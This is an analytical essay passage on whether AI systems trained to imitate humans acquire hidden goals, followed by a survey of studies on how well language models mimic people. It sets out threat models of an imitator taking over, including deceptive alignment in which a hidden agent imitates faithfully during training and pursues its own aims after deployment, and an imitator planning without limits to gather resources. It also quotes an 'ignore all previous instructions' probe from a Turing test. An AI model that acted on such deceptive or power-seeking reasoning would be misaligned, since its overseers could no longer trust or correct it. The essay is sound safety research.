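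## Whether a trained imitator has aims of its own

Yudkowsky's million predictors include dishonest ones, which imitate H faithfully until they get a chance to do harm. No developer would build such a predictor on purpose, so it would have to arise by accident while gradient descent trained a network to imitate H. How likely that is depends on how the network comes to produce H's answers.

The network may have learned something like H's own way of planning, which is called imitating an optimiser. It then plans because H plans, with no further goal behind the imitation. Alternatively, the network may contain a goal-directed process of its own that works out what H would do, which is called optimising in order to imitate.

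Suppose H has to choose which of two log files to read first. A network that imitates an optimiser weighs the files as H would and picks one. A network that optimises in order to imitate tries to predict H's choice, perhaps using facts that H never considers, such as H's habit of opening the shorter file when tired. Both give the same answer, but the second network has a goal that H lacks, which is to predict correctly, and it might have others.

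### The actress and her character

Yudkowsky compared a predictor to an actress who knows you well enough to predict which errors you will make. When she plays you on stage, she performs those errors, but predicting them correctly does not make her as error-prone as you are. Her performance also reveals little about what she wants.

Yudkowsky thought that training on human text produces something more like an actress than the character she plays. He pointed out that people can predict how a flint handaxe will chip without behaving like flint. Similarly, he guessed that a mind able to predict someone's next made-up word would mostly be working out who was speaking and what they were thinking. He concluded that it would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking as humans do.

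The comparison with flint is weaker than it looks, because a network can carry out many of the same steps of reasoning as a person, while a brain cannot fracture like a stone. Carrying out those steps may be the easiest way to predict what the person will write. One reader also noticed that the title of Yudkowsky's essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, is a claim about what GPTs are, while the essay's arguments show only that GPTs are trained to predict.

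In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander explains why the task a network is trained on does not determine how it thinks. He points out that evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but people solving a maths problem do not think about having children. People can even use those brains to choose celibacy, as monks do.

Alexander also describes a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts line breaks in text. The model represents quantities such as its position in the line along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody would have guessed this from the training task. Alexander thinks human brains are about as strange at this level, and mentions a team that found doughnut-shaped structures in the activity of brain cells that track location.

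We therefore cannot infer from a network's prediction task that it thinks like an actress, or from its humanlike writing that it thinks like a person. Strange internal mechanisms are not evidence of strange aims either. For example, a spiral-shaped representation that tracks the number of characters does not involve any plans. The worrying case is a network that contains a planning process with the wrong goal.

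### A planner copied slightly wrong

David Krueger argued in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that imitation is especially likely to produce such a process. People make decisions partly by planning. If a flexible model biased toward simple explanations learns to imitate those decisions well, it should recover something close to the planning behind them. But it probably will not recover that planning exactly, and a slightly different planning process may have goals that nobody intended.

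Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead. The imitator might learn the planning without the limit. If H plans a company's security work one month ahead, the imitator might plan with no end date. H and the imitator could still agree about nearly every log file, but a planner with no end date has much more reason to acquire computers and influence, since it has longer to benefit from them.

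This error is dangerous because it is small. A planner's description is shorter without a limit, so a learner biased toward simplicity may leave the limit out unless the examples show that it matters.

Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was. He allowed that H might know things the imitator does not, in which case the imitator might learn something quite unlike H's planning. Mistakes in the imitation might also be fairly harmless, or developers might be able to choose a kind of model that cannot plan. Such a model would not suit iterated amplification well, because planning how to divide a question is the main thing A[1] has to learn from H.

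Krueger's planner is hard to classify as either an imitator or an optimiser. It plans because H plans, but its goal is no longer H's. In a 2022 online discussion, one participant objected to the distinction for a similar reason, arguing that an imitation of an optimiser is still an optimiser, so the important question is whether its goals match the human's. Another suggested asking directly which kind of network pursues simpler goals or behaves better in new situations.

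Cole Wyeth sees the planner inside an imitator as an advantage. In *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment*, he describes aiming for a faithful simulation of a human, so that the agent in the model is the one the developers wanted rather than one that emerged by accident. Developers could then run the simulation faster as technology advanced and use it as an alignment researcher. Wyeth leaves open how the simulated person could safely improve itself. His argument depends on the simulation being faithful, and Krueger's example shows how an imitation could be unfaithful without anyone noticing.

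### Does optimisation come from imitation, or imitation from optimisation?

In the 2022 discussion, Christiano thought an optimiser could be either "upstream" of the imitation, meaning that its optimisation produces the imitation, or "downstream", meaning that the network optimises only because it imitates people who do. He expected most real systems to be messier than either extreme.

Christiano thought that the language models of the time were clearly closer to imitating optimisers, because he observed that it was much easier to get useful optimisation from them by having them imitate human optimisation. His reason suggests a test. Suppose developers want a model to solve a hard scheduling problem. They could have it imitate an expert working through the problem, or they could give it a text in which the expert's next words depend on the solution, so that the model has to solve the problem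 to predict them. The second method should work well if a powerful goal-directed predictor is producing the imitation.

He did not claim that this would last. He wanted to know whether a misaligned optimiser would appear before or after superhuman behaviour. Each more capable model that still worked by imitation was weak evidence that the change would come later than one might have thought. He saw further weak evidence for this in the close connection between language and the abilities that separate humans from chimpanzees. Without a good argument for an early change, he thought 50% was a more reasonable starting point than confidence either way.

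One participant thought that an optimiser must obviously come before superhuman behaviour, because such behaviour requires optimisation. The reply was that a system can be superhuman without having aims of its own. For example, it could imitate people at high speed, or imitate people who have machines to help them. The participant doubted that running a narrow AI faster would produce a general one.

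Iterated amplification is designed to produce models that imitate people assisted by machines. If the model A[5] only reproduces the work of a human, H, and many copies of the previous model, A[4], its abilities come from that system and not from a goal of its own. But A[5] needs shortcuts to reproduce that work quickly, and nobody chooses what kind of process finds them, so that process could have a goal of its own.

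### When the honest explanation is too long

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued in the same discussion that networks would eventually change from imitating optimisers to optimising in order to imitate. She warned that some of her ideas had become clear to her only that day.

Her argument treats the learner as something like a Bayesian reasoner that halves a hypothesis's starting weight for each extra bit in its description. Such a learner needs realizability to imitate exactly.

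Kosoy thought that existing networks were too small to represent a brain but were getting closer. She expected them to enter a stage she called "pseudorealizability", in which a network can represent H's brain, but only with a description so long that it starts with a tiny weight.

A brain is complicated but not random, so a good enough reasoner could work out some of its features without being told them. For example, it could use the fact that evolution favoured brains that use little energy. Suppose a direct description of how H answers questions takes 1,000,000 bits, and a description of a reasoner that works out part of this from knowledge of evolution and culture takes 900,000. The reasoner starts with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ times as much weight as the direct description. If both predict H's answers equally well, more examples will not change that ratio.

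The reasoner described so far could be a harmless device for drawing conclusions. Kosoy's argument that it would have goals relies on infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped develop about how agents can learn in a world too complicated for them to represent fully. She said the theory suggests that reasoning this sophisticated cannot be completely separated from pursuing goals. The obvious alternative, a complete model of the world that includes H's brain, would take too much computation and need complicated extra rules to connect the modelled world to the data the learner receives.

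If Kosoy is right, the most plausible hypotheses are agents that reason better than the learner does. In her description, the learner wakes up in a world that seems complex and hard to compute. The world makes sense once the learner realises that a fairly simple "deity" made it that way for its own strange reasons.

She expected the change to come before any AI could do a task requiring reasoning as sophisticated as inferring the properties of human brains from the rest of the world. She could not name a concrete milestone for this, although she thought it very believable that the language models of 2022 had not reached it. The argument is therefore hard to test, and its most important step depends on a theory that few people have examined.

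Another participant tried to restate the argument without the theory. A network might learn that people use several methods of reasoning, such as deduction, analogy and searching their visual memory. It could then search for the method that best fits the current question, which is simpler than learning why a particular person prefers one method to another. This version is easier to believe but much less alarming, because the search optimises only the choice of method and there is no obvious reason for it to plan beyond the answer.

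### Short programs and fast programs

Much of the discussion was about whether simplicity is the right measure for predicting if a network would come to reason better than the process that trained it. One participant thought the speed of a reasoning method was a better guide than its simplicity. They pointed out that gradient descent is very simple to describe but uses an enormous amount of computation, and that a network has far less computation for producing an answer than the developers spent on training it. Many simple methods can reason well given a lot of computation, but few can do so with little.

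Kosoy at first took this as a proposal to penalise slow networks. She doubted that it would keep out goal-directed ones, because emulating a brain already takes so much computation that a goal-directed reasoner would add little. The penalty would have to be extreme, which might make learning impractical or make the network worse at handling new questions. The participant explained that they were making a prediction about ordinary training. Kosoy replied that her version of simplicity already accounted for computation by excluding hypotheses that need too much of it, or giving them less weight.

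A third participant argued that ordinary training does not reward a network for reasoning faster than gradient descent, because an algorithm either fits in the network or does not. Developers usually apply regularisation, which favours simpler algorithms among those that fit by discouraging unnecessarily complicated weight settings. Speed would matter greatly if good settings were rare and barely fitted, but experience suggested that they were common.

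The discussion ended without agreement. Developers can also give a model more computation by having it write out long reasoning before it answers. This makes feasible some slow, simple methods that weren't before, but it also makes it easier to imitate H's reasoning directly, so it does not clearly favour either side.

### Six stories about a takeover from inside

Cohen and Hutter defend imitators in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (AI Magazine, November 2025). Their main argument is that an AI that took control of humanity and then let everyone die would be a very poor imitation of any human. They add that training an imitator directs a powerful search towards the safe target of being indistinguishable from humans, so anyone who thinks this search will end in extinction should justify every step of the story.

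They answer six such stories, most of which involve a process inside the imitator that takes over for its own ends. In the Cartesian Demon Argument, from a 2016 essay by Christiano, the predictor takes seriously the idea that intelligent beings elsewhere are supplying its data to influence its world. In the Character Destiny Argument, from a 2022 story by Gwern, the imitator comes to believe that it is a character in a story about a superintelligence and continues the plot. The other four are more directly relevant to iterated amplification.

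The Attention Director Argument comes from a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky. Predicting well sometimes requires deciding what to think about, so a predictor may contain a process that makes those decisions in order to predict accurately. Control over humanity would help with almost any goal, including accurate prediction, so the process will try to get it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, and that the process would not have learned that it could affect the outside world. To make choices, it needs a model of their consequences. A narrow model covers only the computation that leads to the next prediction, while a wider one adds the computer running that computation and its effects on the rest of the Earth. Because engineers work hard to stop computations from affecting the world, the process's choices have only ever affected the computation in its experience.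 The narrow model fits that experience and is simpler. An unusual pattern of calculation might make the hardware send out a signal, but until that first happened, the process would have no reason to look for such a pattern.

One objection is that an imitator of people already has to model the Earth, including its own computer, so the wider model would add no complexity. Cohen and Hutter answer that the Earth contains only the choices the process actually makes, but to choose, the process must also consider choices it will not make. It therefore needs extra rules for inserting an imaginary choice into its model of one particular computer, and these rules make the wider model more complicated.

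Their Simplicity of Optimality Argument is a version of Krueger's. "Do X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", so an imitator may explain some human actions as the best possible ways to do X. It may later pursue X optimally itself, which usually includes taking over the world to make sure X gets done.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain all its examples. A model in which people act like people in most situations but like perfect optimisers in three special ones would be oddly complicated. No human, they argue, has ever planned optimally in the sense that includes taking over the world to make certain of reaching a goal. Even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper are easy to distinguish from such a planner. They expect an advanced learner that has settled on a wrong explanation to correct it if a better one is close.

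The Rational Subroutine Argument comes from a 2023 remark by Yudkowsky. It holds that a system that can simulate people working out how to reach their goals must be able to reason that way itself. The system will then conclude that controlling humans is the best way to reach its own goals, the argument goes, and so it will take control.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the reasoning needed to imitate people is as good, and as lazy, as people's own. They also distinguish making a plan from carrying it out. Suppose the imitator simulates H planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and spending money from a bank account. The planning process produces a list of keystrokes but does not enter them. The plan would take effect by itself only if the process were planning which values to write into its own computer's memory, which imitating H does not involve.

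This answer is convincing when the simulated plan stays inside the network. It is less reassuring when the imitator's outputs control a keyboard, as they would if it were doing H's job, because it then matters a great deal whether the plan is the one H would have made.

### Could a hidden agent survive training?

The Deceptive Alignment Argument comes from *Risks from learned optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). In the argument, a network contains an agent that knows it is in training and that gradient descent would change its weights if it imitated H badly. The agent imitates H well to protect itself, then pursues its own goal once the developers deploy the network. On the training examples, the network is as accurate as an honest imitator.

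Cohen and Hutter point out that the 2019 paper claimed only that this could happen, and that its examples concern agents trained by reward. They then argue that an agent inside an imitator would have little reason to form the necessary beliefs. Training preserves the agent only if it helps with the current prediction, so the agent doesn't need to believe that the world continues after the next weight update, or that some later version of the network will be "itself".

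They also argue that the agent could not protect its weights. The network can imitate H only if some part of it works out what H would do. During training, the only useful thing the agent does is let that part produce the output, and "a rock could do that". Gradient descent could improve the network by using the agent's weights for something more helpful, such as recognising exceptions. The agent can only allow the imitation or interfere with it, which does not give it enough control to keep all its weights from changing.

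The agent might share its weights with the part that imitates H. Cohen and Hutter compare this case to a network that has learned to identify the subject of a picture and the artist on a recording. If developers then train it only on pictures, its ability to recognise artists will fade. They expect the agent's ability to decide whether to imitate H to fade in the same way, since always imitating H would work just as well. They concede that this is not a "knockdown argument" and that it depends on the network's design.

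Yudkowsky's actress needs intelligence to work out what her character would do, but not to decide whether to go on stage each night. Cohen and Hutter expect training to keep the useful prediction and remove the unnecessary decision. Kosoy would presumably reply that the two are inseparable in a good enough predictor. This seems to be the main disagreement between the two sides, and neither has shown that it is right about real networks.

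### How good does the imitator have to be?

Cohen and Hutter assume that an advanced imitation learner will imitate humans well. Christiano expects his imitators to make mistakes everywhere, so Cohen and Hutter's conclusion does not directly apply to them.

An imitator that caused a catastrophe would be imitating H very badly at that moment, but its average score might hardly change, as with the imitator that occasionally destroyed a company's backups. Even the idealised imitator that Cohen and colleagues studied keeps a small probability of switching to pursuing reward. This is consistent with the claim that a single imitator is probably safe, but a large amplified system calls its imitators many times, which gives a rare failure more chances to occur.

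The answer to Krueger depends even more on the quality of the imitation. A learner whose planning lacks a time limit can correct the mistake only if its examples reveal it. Records of somebody's whole working life would show that they do not spend every spare hour acquiring resources for the distant future. But if A[1] learns from small questions, such as whether a message would embarrass its recipient, a planner with a one-month limit and a planner with no limit may give identical answers. Small questions make H easier to copy but provide less evidence of how H plans. However, answering them may require so little planning that A[1] hardly learns to plan.

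The replies to the Attention Director and Rational Subroutine arguments do not depend on such an accurate imitator. They are about what a process inside the network could know and do, and that process would have no more information about the outside world if the network often mispredicted H.

Iterated amplification weakens the Attention Director reply in a different way. In the 2018 experiment, the main model's answers helped produce the examples it later learned from. A process inside the model could therefore find traces of its own earlier choices in its training data. Those traces would be some evidence for the wider model of the choices' consequences. Ordinary training on a fixed set of human text gives no such feedback.

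The main argument is also about imitating a human, which A[1] may do, but A[20] imitates a system that stands in for about a million people. No human has ever taken control of the world, but we have no comparable record for a million workers who each see a small piece of a task.

### When reward supplies more of the skill

Steven Byrnes accepts that imitation makes current language models safer, so he expects systems that rely on it less to be less safe. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), he calls training a language model on text a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior". When the next letter in the text is "a", training makes the model more likely to write "a".

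Byrnes thinks that people imitate because they want to, whereas a language model trained only on text imitates without wanting anything. For example, someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, and avoid it if a person they despise does. On this account, an actress is a poor comparison for such a model, because she has her own reasons for performing.

Byrnes argues that when a language model produces one step of a clever plan, the explanation is "99%" that a human would have written something similar. He illustrates this with invented probabilities that a model will write a correct proof of a difficult theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. Here, training on text accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in the probability, and the two later stages,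 which use reward, account for the other eight.

This helps show how much imitation contributes, but it does not show where a model gets its aims. Many of the 156 doublings go into writing sentences instead of random characters. A few more might be enough to change the purpose for which a model uses everything else it has learned. Byrnes also cautions that a model may behave in an inhuman way in new situations, and that the text it learns from includes fiction and raw data as well as ordinary human behaviour.

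Byrnes expects a model that learns from text to learn mostly kindness that continues when circumstances change, because kindness in human writing is usually genuine. He expects training on ratings to remove rude and incoherent behaviour. But this training cannot distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that comes before a betrayal, so the proportion between them stays the same. Training on checkable results rewards success by any means, so he expects it to increase the share of betrayal. He does not know whether better training could avoid this increase altogether. His pie charts of these changes are sketches that are not based on measurements.

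*Foom & Doom 2* is mainly about a future kind of AI that learns more like a brain does, without direct imitation. If such an AI sees someone queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but it starts wanting to queue only if it already wants ice cream. Byrnes expects that this AI would study people in the same way and treat them as resources, unless developers found a way to write a reward that made it care about them. He also argues that using AIs to help supervise other AIs is unlikely to help much with this kind of system.

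*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) similarly predicts that, without techniques nobody has invented yet, a superintelligence would lie, cheat and steal whenever it benefited. A fictional optimist in the essay objects that this prediction contradicts the evidence from both humans and language models.

A commenter on the February 2026 essay suggested how an optimist might continue. Developers increasingly train language models on reward, so it is becoming less certain that most of the models' ability comes from human text. But even if that training eventually makes the models strongly goal-directed, their goals might still be human-like because they began as imitators of humans. The commenter also noted that the essay's author did not expect models of this kind to reach superintelligence, or to be safe if they did.

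Iterated amplification depends on this possibility if developers distil by reward, which Christiano suspected they would have to do for many applications. A[1] might begin as an imitator of H, while its successors learn more and more of their skill from scores given by the amplified system. Any good intentions A[1] had picked up from H would then have to persist through training that rewards only what the overseer can recognise.

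## What language models show about imitating people

In 2018 Yudkowsky and Christiano had little evidence about how well a machine can imitate a person. Since then, researchers have compared language models with people at predicting text, asked judges to tell the two apart, and checked whether a model gives the same answers as a particular person. The results bear on Yudkowsky's claim that a good imitator of a human must be more capable than a human. They also give some idea of how easily further training disturbs humanlike behaviour, which matters because iterated amplification starts with an imitator and keeps training new ones.

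### Guessing the next token

In an early comparison, *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) showed 60 people random passages from web pages and asked them to guess each token before revealing it. The participants made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, got 56% right on the same collection of pages, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

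Some of this gap may come from the tokens, since people find fragments of words awkward to guess. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. They also estimated people's log loss with a second game, in which 54 players saw two candidate tokens and said how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than small models, but some players found the scoring hard to understand, and anyone bad at stating probabilities would score badly however well they knew the language.

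GPT-2, one of the small models in the second game, could beat people at predicting text even though it wrote less coherently than they do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better partly because they store more general knowledge than people, and that a good next-token predictor may still be bad at planning.

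This confirms Yudkowsky's narrower claim that a human could not do the task GPTs are trained on. It also supports Kulveit's reply, because a system can be superhuman at that task and still be much less capable than a person overall. But the players were predicting strangers' writing, so the game does not measure how hard it is to imitate one person whose work the developers have recorded.

### Passing for human

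Fooling a judge is easier than matching someone's probabilities, and models quickly got better at it. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants each talked for five minutes with either a person or a program. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for people and 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

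The same researchers then ran the harder version of the test that Turing proposed, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and has to pick the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 students and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 games. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time.

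An exact imitation would be judged human in half its games. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so a judge who reversed every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 could therefore pass the test, but its conversation differed detectably from that of the people it was up against.

Both models achieved these scores when prompted to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. When prompted only to convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and Llama 38%. The researchers chose the persona after trying five prompts, so it may work partly because such a person is easy to imitate in a short chat. The models had the same weights in both conditions, so they could already write like this person, but they did not do so reliably without a description.

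GPT-4o, which had no persona, passed for human in only 21% of its games, about the same as ELIZA's 23%, even though GPT-4o was far more capable. Judges tended to be right when they chose as human the witness who didn't know something an AI should know, so a model with broad knowledge has to hide some of it to pass.

The judges mostly made small talk. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and were most accurate when they did something less common, such as making a strange remark or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. A Turing test is also a weak safety standard, because it rules out only the harms a judge can detect, and the witnesses in these games had no way to do anything harmful.

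### Answering as a particular person

Iterated amplification needs an imitation of one particular person, H. The closest experiments build a model of a real person and compare its answers with that person's. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life and views. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, test and games, which showed how consistent their own answers were.

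The researchers gave a language model information about one participant and told it to answer as that participant would. They first used GPT-4o and later repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. The table shows how often each method matched the participants' first answers to 150 survey questions.

| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always giving the group's most common answer | 59.3% |
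| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B trained on other participants' interviews and answers | 75.2% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The simulations are more fairly judged by how far they improve on always giving the most common answer, which requires no knowledge of the person. The interview covers half the distance from that baseline to the participants' own consistency, and the interview and survey answers together cover about two-thirds. Dividing the best score with Opus 5.5, 72.8, by the participants' own consistency, 79.5, gives 92%, but always giving the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation.

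A model can also match participants' answers more often than the participants match their own. In the earlier example, H calls a certain line in a log file suspicious seven times in ten. A model that always says "suspicious" will agree with H 70% of the time. An exact copy would vary as H does, so it would score lower, agreeing with H only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time.

Opus 5.5 behaves more like the model that never varies. When Park and colleagues gave it the same interview as background and asked it the same survey questions twice, it repeated its answers 96% of the time, whereas people repeated theirs about 80% of the time. The older GPT-4o repeated its answers 79% of the time, very close to the 81% rate for the people it was imitating. With every kind of background information, Opus 5.5 matched people's answers 3.5 to 4.5 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did, but the two models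 were indistinguishable on the survey once the researchers corrected for inconsistency in both the people and the models. The older simulations used a more elaborate prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model.

The decision trees, a standard statistical method that cannot understand language, predicted the survey answers about as well as a frontier model. They had an advantage over it because they learned from other people's answers to the same questions. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, had the same advantage and did best of all. So, given the right examples, a system does not need to be very capable to predict someone's answers to narrow questions. Christiano is hoping for this when he wants H to answer only simple questions, although a survey answer involves much less judgement than most of the work H would do.

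Adding interviews and surveys did not make the simulations more accurate in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations with interviews and surveys missed the participants' choices by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for those with only demographic facts and 0.28 for always guessing each game's average. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to send to a stranger, who receives three times that amount and can return some of it. Participants sent 68% on average. The simulations with interviews and surveys sent 52%, close to the 50% that Opus 5.5 sent when given no information about the player.

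Park and colleagues suggest that interviews show the values people express but not how those values turn into choices when money or reputation is at stake. An imitator of H that learned mainly from H's descriptions of how to work would have the same problem. Records of H's actual decisions should help more, but even training on other players' choices was only partly successful. It reduced the average error to 0.24, but the model achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

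### Twins that resemble everyone

Companies already sell "digital twins", which are language models given detailed information about a real person and meant to respond as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions. They then asked both the twins and the humans new questions in 19 studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They registered the studies in advance and measured 164 outcomes.

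They scored each answer by how close it was to the person's real one. On a scale from 1 to 7, for example, a twin that says 6 when the person said 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.746 for a model given 14 demographic facts. The hundreds of extra answers made no statistically significant difference to accuracy.

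The correlations were more favourable to the twins, but low. For each outcome, the researchers checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did too. The average correlation was 0.20, which Peng and colleagues note is about the same as the correlation between people's height and intelligence. Using demographic facts alone gave an average of 0.15.

Part of the disagreement with more encouraging studies comes from how the correlation is calculated. An early version of the interview study calculated it across questions for each participant. Most people give high answers to certain questions and low answers to certain others, so a twin that answers every question like a typical person can do well on that measure. Comparing people on the same question removes this advantage.

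The newer interview simulations seem to capture more about a participant than what a typical person would say. Those given both interviews and survey answers agreed with the participant on 73% of items, but with a simulation given no information about the participant on only 64%. They probably did better than the digital twins because their background information was closer to the test. Park and colleagues removed overlapping questions, but they describe using one set of survey attitudes to forecast another as predicting like from like. The digital twins had to apply information about a person to unfamiliar subjects, and mostly gave the answers people in general would give.

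An imitator of H would face the same problem whenever a question differed from its training examples. Imitating a typical person instead might be harmless, since most people are decent and sensible enough for many jobs, but the imitator would lose the qualities that made the developers choose H.

### Do more capable models imitate better?

The broadest comparison of models is *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 existing datasets from surveys, psychological tests and economic experiments. *SimBench* asked 45 models to predict what share of a group of people chose each possible answer. It scored the predictions by total variation distance, scaled so that a perfect match gets 100 and a guess that all answers are equally common gets 0. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives. A model that predicts 62% scores about 40, because it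 has covered 12 of the 30 points between an even guess of 50% and the truth.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, did roughly that well, scoring 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Within each family of models, scores generally rose by a similar amount with each doubling in size. Across eight models, the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, which fits Yudkowsky's view that an imitator needs its target's abilities.

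Other abilities mattered less. The correlation with advanced competition mathematics was only 0.48, and longer reasoning before answering made little difference, raising one OpenAI model's score from 27.8 to 29.0 and lowering Claude's from 40.8 to 39.5. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning makes a model too rational to predict people who answer by rules of thumb. Eight models are too few for precise correlations, and all are now old, but later results are consistent with these. The twins' answers were also more knowledgeable and rational than people's, and the simulations with Opus 5.5 exaggerated the effects of five psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

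A model can therefore surpass people at many tasks while imitating them poorly. This supports Yudkowsky's view that a program could more easily beat the Go player Shusaku than imitate him, but it doesn't support the further claim that an exact imitator would have to be superhuman. Nobody has built anything close to an exact imitator, so there is no example from which to measure how much ability one needs.

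The distances are also large by the standards of the amplification scheme. On 132 of the survey questions, the best-informed Opus 5.5 simulations, taken as a group, gave answers that differed from the participants' answers by an average total variation of 0.106. The participants' own answers two weeks later differed by 0.020. If each new model could be up to 0.106 away from the system it copies on every question, then with two helpers at each level, A[3] could be up to 0.74 away from its ideal tree. The limit for A[4] would be above 1, the largest possible total variation, so it would not rule out any error. The distances for individual people are probably larger, since errors about different people can cancel out in a group.

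This would be fatal if safety depended on a small distance in each round. Christiano's version can tolerate large distances if the differences are harmless, and many of these look harmless. A model that is a little too rational, or overconfident about what H would say, has not acquired a bad aim. However, the surveys were not designed to detect bad aims.

### A model trained on ten million choices

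Most language models learn about human behaviour indirectly, from what people write. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained on records of the behaviour itself. The records come from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The researchers rewrote each session as text and trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict the participants' choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added weights, equal to 0.15% of the original number.

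The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average log loss on their choices was 0.44 nats, which corresponds to giving people's actual choices a typical probability of about 64%. The loss was 0.58 (about 56%) for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for each kind of experiment. Centaur also beat Llama on experiments outside its training data. For example, after training on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, it could predict how people would play the same game with magic carpets.

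Centaur predicts each choice from everything the real participant did before it. An imitator that takes over someone's job has to continue from its own earlier choices, so its errors can compound. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur this way in three experiments. In one, which involved repeatedly choosing between two options with uncertain rewards, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. Centaur also reproduced some of the variety in how different people learn.

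*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) ran its own test of Centaur on three tasks and found that the model predicts people's choices well, but that its behaviour differs systematically from theirs when it plays by itself. How it plays by itself matters more for iterated amplification, because once A[1] replaces H, nobody will supply H's earlier decisions to keep A[1]'s behaviour close to H's.

Other critics changed the experiments. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike a person's. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall far too many digits and respond at superhuman speed. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when experimenters make simple changes or give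 it absurd instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition*, Liu and Ding (2025) consider understanding instructions a fundamental limitation of the model.

The digits are a real example of Yudkowsky's calculator problem. A person forgets a long number because human memory is limited, but Centaur can look back at the whole text. Superhuman memory doesn't help with this part of the task, and an imitator that has it needs additional training to learn when a person would forget. The failure of imitation is also harmless here, because a better memory would be an improvement in H's replacement.

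Some critics doubt that even a perfect match would show how Centaur works. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a model of behaviour without cognition that could fit almost any data with regular patterns, including data that did not come from people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that outputs alone cannot distinguish a system that thinks from one that does not. Binz and colleagues had looked beyond outputs and found that training made Centaur's internal activity more similar to brain activity, though it was not trained on brain data. This is some evidence of similar processing, but it cannot show whether a model is more like Yudkowsky's actress or her character.

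On the wider benchmark, Centaur scored 8.5 and the ordinary assistant version of a similar Llama model scored 16.6. Training on ten million human choices made Centaur much better at imitating people in laboratory experiments, but did not make it better at imitating people in general than a model trained to be a helpful assistant.

### From imitator to assistant

A pretrained model has learned only to continue text, most of it written by people, so it is the closest thing to a pure imitator on a large scale. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. Comparing the two versions shows some of what the later training changes.

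Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of pretrained and assistant language models. Where people mostly agreed, the assistant version predicted their answers better, by up to 40 points. Its advantage shrank as disagreement increased, and where people were most divided, the pretrained version did better. The relationship between disagreement and the assistant version's advantage was nearly linear, with a correlation of −0.94.

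They explain this with the two directions of KL divergence. Pretraining minimises KL(human‖model), which preserves variety. Training on ratings favours the opposite direction and lets a model concentrate on one highly rated answer, like the driver who keeps to one side of an obstacle. They estimated that better understanding of the instructions added about 6.5 points and that the loss of variety took away about 1.7.

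The researchers read the pretrained models' predictions from their token probabilities but asked the assistants to write out percentages, because each method worked better for that kind of model. Some of the difference between the versions may come from this difference in method.

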